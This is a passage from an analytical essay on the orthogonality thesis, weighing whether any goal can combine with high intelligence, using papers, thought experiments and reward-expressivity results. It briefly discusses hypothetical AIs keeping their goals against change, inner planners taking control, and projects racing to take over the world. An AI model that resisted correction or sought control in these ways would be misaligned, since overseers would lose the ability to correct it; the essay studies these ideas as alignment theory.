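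$$\forall b\;\exists g:\ b\text{ cannot hold }g\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists g\;\forall b:\ b\text{ cannot hold }g.$$

Even if every body makes some goals impossible, each goal could still be possible for some body. Similarly, every suitcase is too small for something, but that doesn't mean there is something too big for every suitcase. Lincoln Cannon's own examples fit this reply. He says that a normal dog probably couldn't have the goal of turning itself into a butterfly, but he can imagine a superintelligent descendant of humanity having it.

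A different body helps less with goals that undermine themselves. It may delay the result, as the sealed chip does for the agent that wants to be stupid. An agent that wants to destroy its surroundings can also be highly intelligent until it succeeds. But no body lets such agents achieve their goals and stay intelligent afterwards. Lincoln Cannon is right that there are innumerable goals like this. There are also innumerable goals that aren't like this, so we can't tell from his claim how much of the thesis is left. He thinks that what is left is still momentous, and warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have goals compatible with ours.

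### Would a general intelligence reject a foolish goal?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They distinguish instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on the goals themselves. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they think the usual warnings about superintelligence assume an agent with general intelligence, and they see no good reason to expect the thesis to hold for general intelligence.

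Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult may realise that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Another of their examples is a vastly improved machine for playing the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that it might decide to rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the board couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

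Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI could consider changing its goal but would probably decide against it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it would usually keep its present goal. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser changed its goal, and offered to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then agree to change, but for the sake of the paperclips.

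The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to maximise paperclips only until something worthier came along.

This answer is consistent, but if any agent that gives up a goal after reflection never really had it, then no such change can count as evidence against the thesis. A critic could also accept the answer and claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent has the extra clause about worthier goals. The free-body claim would then be false, because no highly intelligent agent could want only paperclips. Häggström's reply clarifies what the critic has to defend but doesn't refute it. He acknowledges that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, leaves some of these issues unsettled.

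Whether the orthogonality thesis holds depends largely on what we mean by intelligence. If intelligence includes being moved by good reasons to change one's goals, and there are good reasons not to care only about paperclips, then a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible by definition. If intelligence requires only the ability to think about such reasons, Häggström's machine has that ability. And if intelligence is skill at finding means to ends, Müller and Cannon agree that the thesis holds. The argument is the same whatever body the agent has, so nobody could answer it by proposing a different one.

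### How much "more or less any goal" leaves out

The free-body claim is false if it covers every goal. In mathematics, a goal could be any way of assigning values to endless histories, and there are infinitely more of these than there are finite descriptions, so almost none of them would fit in a finite memory. This is less serious than it sounds, because nobody could ever describe one of these goals.

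The claim is more useful if it covers only goals that an agent could store and use in its decisions, and that don't require it to be unintelligent. This version is probably true at high levels of intelligence, if intelligence means skill at finding means to ends. None of the constraints rules out such a goal in every body, and Armstrong's examples make it hard to see what could. But he hasn't proved that there are no other exceptions. In his draft, he admits that his argument is weaker against the view that a few goals are out of reach for any superintelligence we could design than against the view that most are.

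The claim has more exceptions at low intelligence, since a very stupid agent may be unable to recognise progress towards a subtle goal. These exceptions matter little to anyone worried about superintelligence. Bostrom's example goals, such as making paperclips, counting sand and calculating pi, are easy to describe and don't require the agent to be stupid.

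## Testing the stricter intermediate claim: does an unusual goal cost extra?

Armstrong's arguments make it likely that some clever agent could want paperclips, but they don't show how hard such an agent would be to build. It might need ten times the computing power of an equally clever agent with more ordinary goals. Yudkowsky rejects this possibility in his strong form of the thesis. He thinks wanting paperclips for their own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of making them.

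This allowance matters for some very difficult goals. Arbital describes an agent that wants a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. Nobody knows how to bring that about, so the agent would make no progress however intelligent it was. Yudkowsky attributes this to the goal rather than the agent.

### The offer of payment

Yudkowsky asks us to suppose that aliens arrive and credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble responding. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that produced a lot. We would also keep growing food, because we couldn't make paperclips if we starved.

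How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on why anyone is asking. Even without the aliens, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same question, so Yudkowsky concludes that it could be at least as good at making them as we would be if someone paid us. He says he would be wrong if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because a mental defect hid from it how pointless they were, and the defect also made it a worse planner than a paid agent.

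Arbital argues that we can change what an agent prefers without affecting its predictions, because preferences aren't facts about the physical world. We have no similar reason to think that we could change its arithmetic harmlessly, so an argument like this for a brilliant mind that wants paperclips doesn't extend to one that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replaces the aliens with someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would keep going even if the cubes were boring, unless something more interesting paid as well. According to the supplement, for any mind that can work out how to make cubes for money, there is another possible mind with those calculations "hooked right into the action system", and that mind wouldn't stop out of boredom either.

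The supplement makes a slightly weaker claim than Arbital does. It says that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means, which allows for a little extra difficulty and a few exceptions. It also acknowledges that any particular method of growing AIs will instil some preferences more easily than others, which is consistent with the strong form.

### What the paid worker already has

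Hunger makes the cube-seller eat before she faints, and pain keeps her fingers out of the press. She learned much of what she knows about metal and people as a curious child, long before she thought of selling cubes. If we connect her calculations about cubes directly to her muscles, we also have to decide what to do with her other drives.

If we leave them alone, she will want other things besides cubes, but if we remove them, something else has to serve their functions. Arbital argues that planning can. An agent needn't love science to run experiments, as long as it understands at least as well as we do why experiments are useful later. It can also recognize, if we can, that a little curiosity would help it make more paperclips.

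This answer works better for an agent that already knows a lot than for a beginner. A baby crawls towards the cat without first estimating the long-term value of knowing about cats, and it couldn't make that estimate without the knowledge it gets by crawling around. An agent that had to learn everything from scratch might therefore need drives that it couldn't yet justify. Even an experienced agent would have to think about when to eat, while we can rely on hunger with little effort.

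An argument from embodiment could attack the strong form here, but a critic would have to show that the agent must want these things for their own sake. A robot could have a circuit that sends it to the charger when its battery is low and still want only cubes. The critic would also have to show that the extra cost remains in every body. The no-extra-cost reading lets the designer choose the body, so showing that a human body would suit a cube-maker badly isn't enough. The designer could also copy an experienced agent's knowledge instead of raising a new agent.

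The offer of payment doesn't rule out extra difficulty in having an unusual goal, because the paid agent already has a working set of drives. A commenter on the Arbital entry notices a similar gap. The argument seems to be about how hard different goals are to accomplish, whereas the thesis requires a claim about how hard they are to hold.

### Between independence and convergence

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that the strong form is false for reasons that have little to do with bodies. She begins with Bostrom's phrase "could in principle", pointing out that every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible, but some are much more natural and likely than others. How likely a combination is matters more for forecasting what AIs will want than whether it is possible.

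Taylor therefore concentrates on the strong form, and interprets it as a claim about the length of programs. Let $K(n)$ be the amount of code needed for intelligence of level $n$, $K(g)$ the amount needed to specify goal $g$, and $K(n,g)$ the amount needed for an agent with both. The strong form then implies roughly that

$$K(n,g)\approx K(n)+K(g)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If we weight programs by length as Solomonoff did, any extra code also makes an agent less likely.

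An agent could take more or fewer bits than the equation gives. Suppose that a certain level of intelligence takes a million bits and a goal takes 500. If the whole agent took 1,002,000 bits, that would be about 1,500 more than the sum. It might instead take 1,000,050, about 450 fewer than the sum, because the goal could reuse ideas that the rest of the program already contained. Taylor expects savings of this kind. For example, an agent that understood the world through certain algebraic structures could need few extra bits to value things described in the same terms.

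If some goals were easier to build into an agent than the equation predicts, the equation would be false. That would not clearly refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that the paperclip agent involves no extra difficulty, because other goals being easier would not make the paperclip goal harder. Besides, a very clever agent that had seen an office would need the concept of a paperclip whatever it wanted, so the paperclip goal might be easier too.

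Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She associates this view with the philosopher Nick Land and calls it the diagonality thesis. She objects that even ideal reasoning leaves some questions open, including what to want and what probability to assign to untestable claims.

She takes a middle view, that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't bring all agents to the same ones. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only about 3 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean they are independent and 0 would mean they line up completely. She admits that the question behind this number is unclear.

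### Can we separate what an agent wants from what it believes?

Taylor doubts that real agents divide neatly, as many people picture, into beliefs that approach the truth as the agent gets cleverer and values that stay the same. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent gives every possible state of the world a probability and every outcome a value, then picks the action with the best average result, but no real agent has the computing power to do this in a complicated world.

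Agents with less computing power tend to have muddled preferences. Someone who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. Clever agents have a reason to remove such loops, so Taylor concludes that the kind of preferences an agent has depends partly on its intelligence.

She is probably right, but this excludes very few of the goals that people worry about. An agent that wants only paperclips doesn't have circular preferences. A reply in the Arbital comments points out that the arguments that rely on orthogonality still work if we exclude agents with such preferences.

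Taylor also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of rain, and getting wet would cause her 6 units of misery. Leo thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and getting wet would cause him only 2 units. Carrying an umbrella causes either of them 1 unit of misery on a dry day and none on a wet day.

| | Expected cost without umbrella | Expected cost with umbrella |
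|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Leo | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Both take the umbrella. They would also agree if umbrellas became more annoying, because Maya's expected costs are always one and a half times Leo's. In general, we can multiply the probability of each world $w$ by some positive number $k(w)$ and divide the value of every outcome in that world by the same number. If $a$ is an action, $P$ and $U$ are the old probabilities and values, and $P'$ and $U'$ are the new ones, then

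$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(a,w)=c\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w).$$

The constant $c$ keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. It is the same for every action, so the agent's choices don't change.

Taylor argues that if we can always trade beliefs for values in this way, values probably depend on intelligence, since beliefs clearly do. She considers this argument weaker than her one about muddled preferences. Being able to make the trade shows that an observer can describe one agent in two ways, but redescribing an agent doesn't make it harder to build.

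Her more detailed model of a limited mind is logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A growing number of programs bet on the statements, and a theorem-prover settles the bets. For a statement that nobody can prove or disprove, the final probability can be almost anything consistent with the other probabilities, so more thinking doesn't force agreement. But the probabilities do shift as the algorithm runs, and if we added a symbol for how good an outcome is, its judgements of goodness would shift in the same way.

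A designer could try to avoid this by writing down a fixed goal and using the algorithm only to make predictions. Taylor replies that such simple divisions tend to fail when the system has enough computing power. A system that searches huge numbers of programs for good predictors may find one that is a planner with aims of its own, and this planner may take control. She concludes that any workable division between beliefs and values will look quite different from the obvious one.

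Preventing such takeovers would take effort, but no goal would be at a disadvantage if the effort were the same for every goal. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano suggests that the effort might differ. A powerful agent may have to work constantly to keep its internal processes serving its goal, while an agent that wanted only to expand its own influence might let its character drift and avoid that work. Wanting paperclips would then take extra effort of the sort the strong form rules out.

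Arbital cites mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves without losing their goals, and the designer can give these agents any goal. But by early 2017, the most advanced of these models needed computing time that grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential. For a problem of size 10, that could mean $2^{1024}$ steps, a number with 309 digits. According to Arbital, a critic must now claim that we could make these models efficient for an agent that protects sapient life but not for one that makes paperclips. That claim would be strange, but Christiano's point is that we can learn nothing about efficiency from models with unlimited resources.

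### What happens to a goal when concepts change

Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose someone had built a robot whose goal was to get as much phlogiston as possible, and the robot then learned that burning things take up oxygen instead. Its original goal doesn't settle whether it would burn everything in sight or decide that it had nothing left to do.

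Taylor thinks that something similar can happen to any goal about the physical world. We express goals in terms of the things we believe exist, and a more intelligent agent will tend to revise those beliefs. It could translate its new picture of the world back into the old one and apply the old goal there, but Taylor finds the known ways of doing this unsatisfying. She suspects that paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and would seem an increasingly unnatural category to more intelligent ones, in which case intelligence would affect goals by changing the concepts used to express them.

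She also observes that people who think longer about certain questions tend to change what they value. For example, someone might care about always being made of the same atoms until they learned that physics doesn't distinguish one atom from another of the same kind. Taylor finds it hard to see how this person's deeper values could have stayed the same while only their beliefs changed. That explanation also has the same weakness as Häggström's reply about worthier goals, since it would explain away any change of values.

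Yudkowsky has a better reply, based on the offer of payment. If the aliens had offered us a million dollars for every unit of phlogiston, we would have been just as puzzled as the robot. The difficulty comes from the goal itself, which the strong form already allows for. Although a paid worker could ask the aliens what they meant, the designer of an unpaid robot could include a longer definition from the start.

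Taylor largely accepts the payment argument, although she would put the payment in the far future, and perhaps in another universe, to make believing in it more like having a final goal. But she thinks the argument supports her own view, because as we became more intelligent, we would change our minds about which aliens to trust and what they would count as a paperclip, and our plans would change too. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have no aliens to worry about. It would still have to decide what counts as a paperclip, and how serious that problem is depends on how often it meets borderline cases.

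*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, but argues that it would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and a crude human idea of bent wire. Rivals that pursued power directly could skip this work. The post doesn't estimate the amount of work, but human engineers who know about atoms easily recognise a paperclip, which suggests it would usually be very small.

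However, even a small handicap could matter in a race. Christiano imagines two projects competing to take over the world, whose productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of about two. If one is 5 per cent less productive than the other, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to about 48. He calls losses of this size regrettable but far from catastrophic. He worries more that people will carelessly argue that one approach is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent.

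### A planner and a set of reflexes

How much work it takes to change an agent's goal depends on how the agent stores it. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a design with three separate parts: a model of the world, a planner, and a reward function that ranks outcomes. An engineer can replace the reward function and leave the rest alone. Many learning systems instead acquire habits that work for one reward and may work badly for another. People build such systems because planning every step is slow.

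To see the trade-off, suppose that a building has 100 rooms with four doors each, and every room is within five doors of every other. One robot has a map that records where each door leads, which takes 400 entries, and one more entry that names the room it wants to reach. Before every move it checks all the routes of five doors, and there are

$$4^5=1{,}024$$

of these. Another robot has no map and no planner. It has 100 reflexes, one for each room, such as "in room 12, take the left door".

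Both robots are heading for the room with the paperclips when their owner decides she wants staples instead. She changes one entry in the planner. In the other robot, she has to check all 100 reflexes, since any of them might now lead the wrong way. If nobody has kept a map, someone must also find out again where the 400 doors lead.

But using the reflexes takes much less computation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains that collecting correct solutions and learning from them takes a lot of work, but each later use takes very little. Suppose the owner has a map and works out each reflex by checking 1,024 routes, so that a complete set takes 102,400 checks. If looking up a reflex counts as one check, the totals for each goal are as follows.

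| Moves before the goal changes | Checks by the planner | Checks for the reflexes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 102,410 |
| 100 | 102,400 | 102,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,240,000 | 112,400 |

The planner takes less work if the owner changes the goal often. If she keeps one goal for 10,000 moves, the reflexes take about a ninetieth as much work as the planner.

This means that changing an agent's goal takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't mean that a staple goal takes more than a paperclip goal. Building a set of reflexes for either from nothing takes 102,400 checks. Several commenters on *Orthogonality is expensive* objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents someone could design, not whether a finished agent can switch goals. The post distinguishes the two and states that it concerns only switching.

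Reflexes could even give an advantage to an agent with an odd final goal. Someone who sells cubes for money has to stay ready to do something else when the money runs out, but a machine that only ever wanted cubes could have all its habits tuned to making them.

A body can change these numbers. If the floors sloped towards the paperclip room, a robot on wheels could roll there without reflexes, while a robot that wanted staples would still need them. But someone could build another robot, or another building, that favoured staples. Embodiment would create a problem for the strong form only if every body favoured the same goal. The best candidate is self-preservation, since any lasting agent already needs some means of keeping itself running. An agent that wanted nothing else could use the same machinery for its final goal. That might not save much, though, because the whole goal is only one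 of the planner's 401 entries.

Christiano thinks the goal may not stay so small. Perhaps a system can't act competently on a large scale unless its goal shapes the details of what it does at smaller scales. An agent with a complex goal would then do at least slightly more work than one with a simple goal. It could store a short instruction to do whatever is written in a certain envelope, but even that might take more space than the simplest goal.

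### How much of the strong form is left

None of these objections shows that a clever agent with an unusual goal can't exist. Taylor thinks some of her arguments may cast doubt even on the weak form, but they mostly show that certain combinations are awkward or likely to drift. Goals are easy to replace in an agent built like the planner, but not in one built from reflexes. *Orthogonality is expensive* places humans and powerful deep-learning systems somewhere between the two.

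Yudkowsky's claim that an unusual goal adds no extra difficulty is probably too strong to defend. The payment argument makes it hard to believe that a paperclip goal adds much difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a small amount, which nobody has measured. The supplement's claim, "almost never that much harder," is more plausible. It is least certain for complicated goals, and Christiano thinks human values are much more likely to be an exception than paperclips. If he is right, a machine that cared about what people care about would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Wei Dai, replying to Taylor, argues that it matters as much as ever which values superintelligent machines have, as long as they could end up with different ones and only some would be acceptable to us.

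## Testing the fixed-body claim: what can one body be made to pursue?

Yudkowsky's designer can choose any body, but the owner of a robot usually can't. Her machine has a fixed amount of memory and fixed sensors and motors, and she can change only its program. According to the fixed-body claim, for any goal this machine can hold and any level of intelligence it can reach, some program will combine the two.

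A body may be unable to store a goal, sense a difference, bring about an outcome or finish a computation. If such a limit rules out a goal, the fixed-body claim does not cover that goal. If the limit only lowers the goal's ceiling (the best score any program can reach for it), the claim still covers it, and we have to ask whether a clever agent in this body could have that goal.

### A robot with a lamp it cannot see

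Suppose a robot looks after a greenhouse. It has a thermometer, a dial that sets the temperature to any whole number from 16 to 25 degrees, and a button that toggles a lamp. The robot has no light sensor, and the lamp gives off no heat. Each morning the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the programmer doesn't know which.

If the goal is for the greenhouse to be at 20 degrees at noon, the best program succeeds every day, and a program that picks a setting at random succeeds one day in ten. If the goal is for the lamp to be on at noon, all that matters is whether the robot presses the button an even or an odd number of times. Let $q$ be the chance that the number is odd. The robot succeeds if the lamp started on and the number is even, or if the lamp started off and the number is odd, so its chance of success is

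$$\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12.$$

Since $q$ cancels out, every program succeeds exactly half the time.

| Goal | Best program | Random program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees | 100% | 10% |
| Lamp on, no light sensor | 50% | 50% |
| Lamp on, with light sensor | 100% | 50% |

With a light sensor, a good program can check the lamp and press the button only if the lamp is off, so skill starts to matter. But the sensor is part of the body, so the last row describes a different robot.

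Without the sensor, a skilled robot can still want the lamp on, although its skill doesn't help it get the lamp on. Suppose the owner, who can see the lamp, promises to leave it on whenever the greenhouse is at 20 degrees, and the programmer writes this promise into the robot's memory. A robot that wants the lamp on now has a reason to keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees, and it could do so as well as a robot that cares only about the temperature.

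Bennett makes the related point, in his paper on computational dualism, that intelligence doesn't help someone whose purpose is to find meaning in random noise. He also doubts that making people more intelligent would improve their driving. He measures how useful intelligence is for a task by comparing the weakest correct policy, the one that leaves the most open, with the strongest. This usefulness can vary between tasks for the same body. A mathematician can spend her life buying lottery tickets, and in the same way an agent can be intelligent even if its goal gives it little use for intelligence.

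### When the goal competes with the planner for memory

Suppose the greenhouse robot has 1,000 bits of memory. It takes 4 bits to specify one of the ten temperatures. A timetable with a separate temperature for each of the 168 hours in a week takes 672 bits, and one for every hour of the year takes 35,040. Unless a rule short enough to fit in memory can describe the yearly timetable, the robot can't store it, so this body rules out that goal.

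The weekly timetable is a bigger problem for the fixed-body claim. Suppose the crudest program that can follow a timetable takes 100 bits and the best planner takes 800. The robot can store the weekly timetable with the crude program, or a single temperature with the best planner. But the weekly timetable and the best planner together need 1,472 bits, which is more than the robot can store. The robot can have this goal or this level of intelligence, but it can't have both at once.

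This is a real counterexample, but it links intelligence to the length of a goal, not its content. A timetable that overheated and killed the plants would take as much memory as one that kept them healthy.

Goals about the past can need even more memory. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues consider goals that rank whole histories of what an agent has observed and done. If the ranking is rational in the standard sense, we can turn it into a reward for each step, equal to the change in the value of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering the whole history. If the robot took a reading every minute, a day's readings would fill 5,760 bits. Some goals about the past need much less memory. For example, the robot needs only one bit to record whether the temperature has ever fallen below 18 degrees.

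### Missing sensors, stuck dials and slow processors

Whether a missing sensor removes a goal depends on what we count as a goal. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals about what the agent observes from goals about what its designer observes. The robot can't have the first kind of goal about the lamp, because the same readings and button presses leave the lamp on half the time and off the other half. But its designer can see the lamp and may want it on. If we let agents have goals about things they can't observe, as people do, then the missing sensor only lowers the robot's highest possible success rate from 100 per cent to 50.

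The designer might try to help by sending the robot a reward whenever the lamp is on. The robot could then tell from the reward whether the lamp was on, so the reward would work as a light sensor.

We also can't work out the ceiling from a list of sensors alone, because what a program can detect depends partly on its skill. If the lamp gave off a little heat, a clever program with a thermometer but no light sensor could work out whether the lamp was on, while a stupid one might miss the connection.

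Now suppose the dial is stuck at 16 degrees. The ceiling for keeping the greenhouse at 20 degrees falls to zero, but the robot can still have that goal. If someone repaired the dial, the same program would turn it to 20. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) allows for this by stating the orthogonality thesis as the claim that there can be optimizers that pursue any state of the world, "possible or not".

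A slow processor usually lowers the ceiling too. Suppose the robot has to water 15 trays in whichever order takes the least time. There are

$$15!\approx 1.3\times10^{12}$$

possible orders, and a robot that checked a million of them per second would need about 15 days. Better methods need far fewer checks, but with enough trays they would also be too slow. The robot would have to settle for a good order instead of the best one.

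The robot loses the goal only if it can't tell which of two plans would serve that goal better. Bostrom notes that a goal that plays no part in an agent's decisions may not be the agent's own. A slow processor limits how intelligent the robot can be, whatever its goal. Adding sensors and memory won't always help, because a body that can register too many facts may make its tasks intractable, as Bennett points out.

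### Tasks that a reward function cannot express

Engineers often give a robot a goal through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. The standard kind of reward is "Markov", meaning it depends only on the latest step, such as the robot's current situation and action. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward. If Markov rewards were enough to express every goal this way, an engineer could specify any goal by choosing the right reward for each step.

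Abel, Dabney and colleagues test this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, who maximises reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events Bob might go through. The rankings let Alice say more than "reach the flag", which leaves open whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all earn the same total reward and every other policy earns less.

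Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes at least one that no Markov reward can express in some environment. In one example, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. The reward for moving left from one square can't depend on what the robot does on other squares, so no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest.

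A smaller example shows why. The robot visits room A and then room B, and presses a red or a green button in each. Alice wants it to press different colours in the two rooms. Its total reward, $V$, is the reward for its choice in A plus the reward for its choice in B, so

$$V(\text{red},\text{green})+V(\text{green},\text{red})=V(\text{red},\text{red})+V(\text{green},\text{green}).$$

The acceptable policies' total and the unacceptable policies' total are sums of the same four rewards, so they are equal. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable total would be larger, which is impossible. Giving later rewards less weight doesn't help, because it multiplies both rewards in room B by the same number.

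In another of their examples, Alice wants the robot to stay in room A for ever, and also to be disposed to press red if it were in room B. A robot that stays in A but would press green in B earns the same reward, because it never enters B, so no reward function can favour the disposition Alice wants.

These failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition they tested, using small environments. Under nearly every condition, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. But even if a suitable reward function exists for each of several environments, there may not be one that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know which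 environment Bob will be in.

### Is this a limit of the body?

The two-button task would be easy for a robot with one spare bit of memory. It could record which button it pressed in room A, and Alice could treat "in B after pressing red" and "in B after pressing green" as different situations, with a reward of 1 for pressing the other colour. According to Bowling and colleagues, a follow-up paper by Abel and others resolves the counterexample in a similar way, by constructing richer states. The fix changes only the program and the way Alice gives rewards if the robot already has a spare bit, but otherwise she needs a different body.

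A programmer could also skip the reward and write an instruction to press different colours. The theorem therefore shows a limit on what one language for goals can express, and a body may be able to hold many goals that this language can't describe.

Bowling and colleagues later proved that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms, provided the discount on later rewards can vary from step to step. Four of the axioms are the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The new one is, roughly, that putting the same step before two possible futures may weaken a preference between them but can't reverse it. The two-button task violates this axiom because green is the better choice in room B after pressing red, and red is better after pressing green.

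Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, find that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in the three families they study. Markov rewards can express a task with several objectives only if it amounts to adding them up with fixed weights, so they can't express the goal of an owner who cares only about the colder of two greenhouses. They also can't generally express risk aversion about the total reward, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The "modal" tasks concern what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does.

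A richer language for specifying objectives can express more goals, but it tends to be harder to use. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that rewards made up of several numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives and finds none that is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current methods. An engineer may therefore find it hard to train a robot to pursue a goal, even if the robot's body could easily store it.

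### Is the fixed-body claim trivial?

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because in practice a robot rarely finds the best one. They point out that under a looser definition, where a task is a single policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, a Markov reward could express every task and their question would be trivial.

The fixed-body claim can become trivial in a similar way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that if a system's behaviour is optimal for some problem, we may attribute the corresponding goal and beliefs to it. On this view, we could say the robot whose dial is stuck at 16 degrees wants the greenhouse to be at 16. This may be a useful way to describe behaviour, and it gives a sense in which Bennett is right that every body is optimal for the right goal. But if we admitted only the goals a body already pursued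 well, the claim that it could pursue them well would be trivial.

Bowling and colleagues raise the related worry that if a goal is just a rule for what to do in every situation, achieving it only requires following the rule, which takes very little intelligence.

We can avoid this by counting any goal the body can represent, whether or not it pursues that goal well. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho treat goals as representations that combine with knowledge to guide behaviour. They describe a standard test in which experimenters move the water in a rat's maze. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little training, that is evidence that its goal was to find water. If it keeps going there, it may only have a habit.

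We can use a similar test on the greenhouse robot. Suppose one copy of the robot wants the lamp on and another wants it off. Neither can see the lamp, so both leave the button alone and behave identically. If a programmer then adds the fact "the lamp is off" to each robot's memory, the robot that wants the lamp on presses the button and the other doesn't. This suggests the robots had different goals before the change, even though neither could do better than chance at achieving them. If we count goals like these, the fixed-body claim is no longer the tautology that robots succeed at whatever they succeed at.

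The claim says more if one general skill can serve many goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* describes an agent that takes its goal as an input. The 2026 paper defines a goal-conditioned policy as a function

$$\pi(h,\psi),$$

where $h$ is the agent's history so far and $\psi$ is the goal. For each goal, the function gives an ordinary policy. The greenhouse robot might have a model of how heat spreads, a planner and 4 bits that name the target temperature. Changing those 4 bits would change its goal without affecting its understanding of heat.

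Suppose we can divide a program into a skill, $s$, and a stored goal, $g$. Using the earlier symbols for an agent's goal and level, with $G$ for the set of goals the skill has to serve, we can write the shared-skill version of the fixed-body claim as

$$\forall n\in N_b\;\exists s\;\forall g\in G:\quad F(b,(s,g))=g\ \text{ and }\ I(b,(s,g))=n.$$

For any level of intelligence the body can reach, there must be a single skill that works with every goal in $G$. The ordinary fixed-body claim requires less, since it allows a completely different program for each goal.

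The shared-skill claim could easily be false. The planner that could find any of 100 rooms needed 401 entries of memory, while a set of reflexes for one room needed only 100. In a body with space for 150 entries, an engineer could install reflexes for any one room but not the planner. She could still change the robot's goal, but only by replacing many of its reflexes. Whether one skill can serve many goals therefore depends on the particular body, and we can't settle it by defining our terms.

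### The verdict

The fixed-body claim is false if it covers every goal a body can store. The weekly timetable is a counterexample for the greenhouse robot, and the same problem arises in any body where a long enough goal leaves too little memory for the best planner.

Bostrom's "more or less" doesn't help if we count every possible string of bits as a goal. With the crude program, the greenhouse robot has 900 bits left for its goal, and with the best planner it has 200. Only one in

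$$2^{900}/2^{200}=2^{700}$$

of the goals that fit with the crude program would also fit with the best planner. But nearly all of these goals are long, patternless timetables that nobody would want.

The goals people worry about are much shorter. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold 64 billion bits, and a page of 3,000 characters takes about 24,000, less than a millionth of that. The page is short partly because its reader already knows what the words mean. A robot would also need to store those concepts, but a clever planner would need many of them whatever its goal was.

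For goals like these, the fixed-body claim is probably true of general-purpose computers with plenty of memory. They can run a planner that stores its goal separately, and nothing about the computer makes the planner worse at pursuing paperclips than staples. The planner still has to be able to use the goal to compare plans, and the goal mustn't require the agent to be stupid. There may be a very low limit on how well some of these goals can be achieved, as with the lamp goal, but that doesn't make the agent less intelligent.

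The fixed-body claim is less informative about specialised machines. If a chess computer's wiring fixed its goal and an engineer could change only how well it planned, the claim would be true only because the machine could have just one goal. To know what someone could make a machine pursue, we also have to know how many goals it can hold. And if a machine has too little memory or too slow a processor to be highly intelligent with any goal, the claim gives no reason to fear that it will become a highly intelligent paperclip-maker.

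## Do evolution and training tie values to intelligence?

A phone may be able to run a clever program whose goal is to make paperclips, but some process has to produce that program. Evolution produced animal minds, and training produces most of today's AI systems. If these processes usually produce intelligence with particular values, some possible combinations of intelligence and values might almost never occur.

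### How survival shaped animal minds

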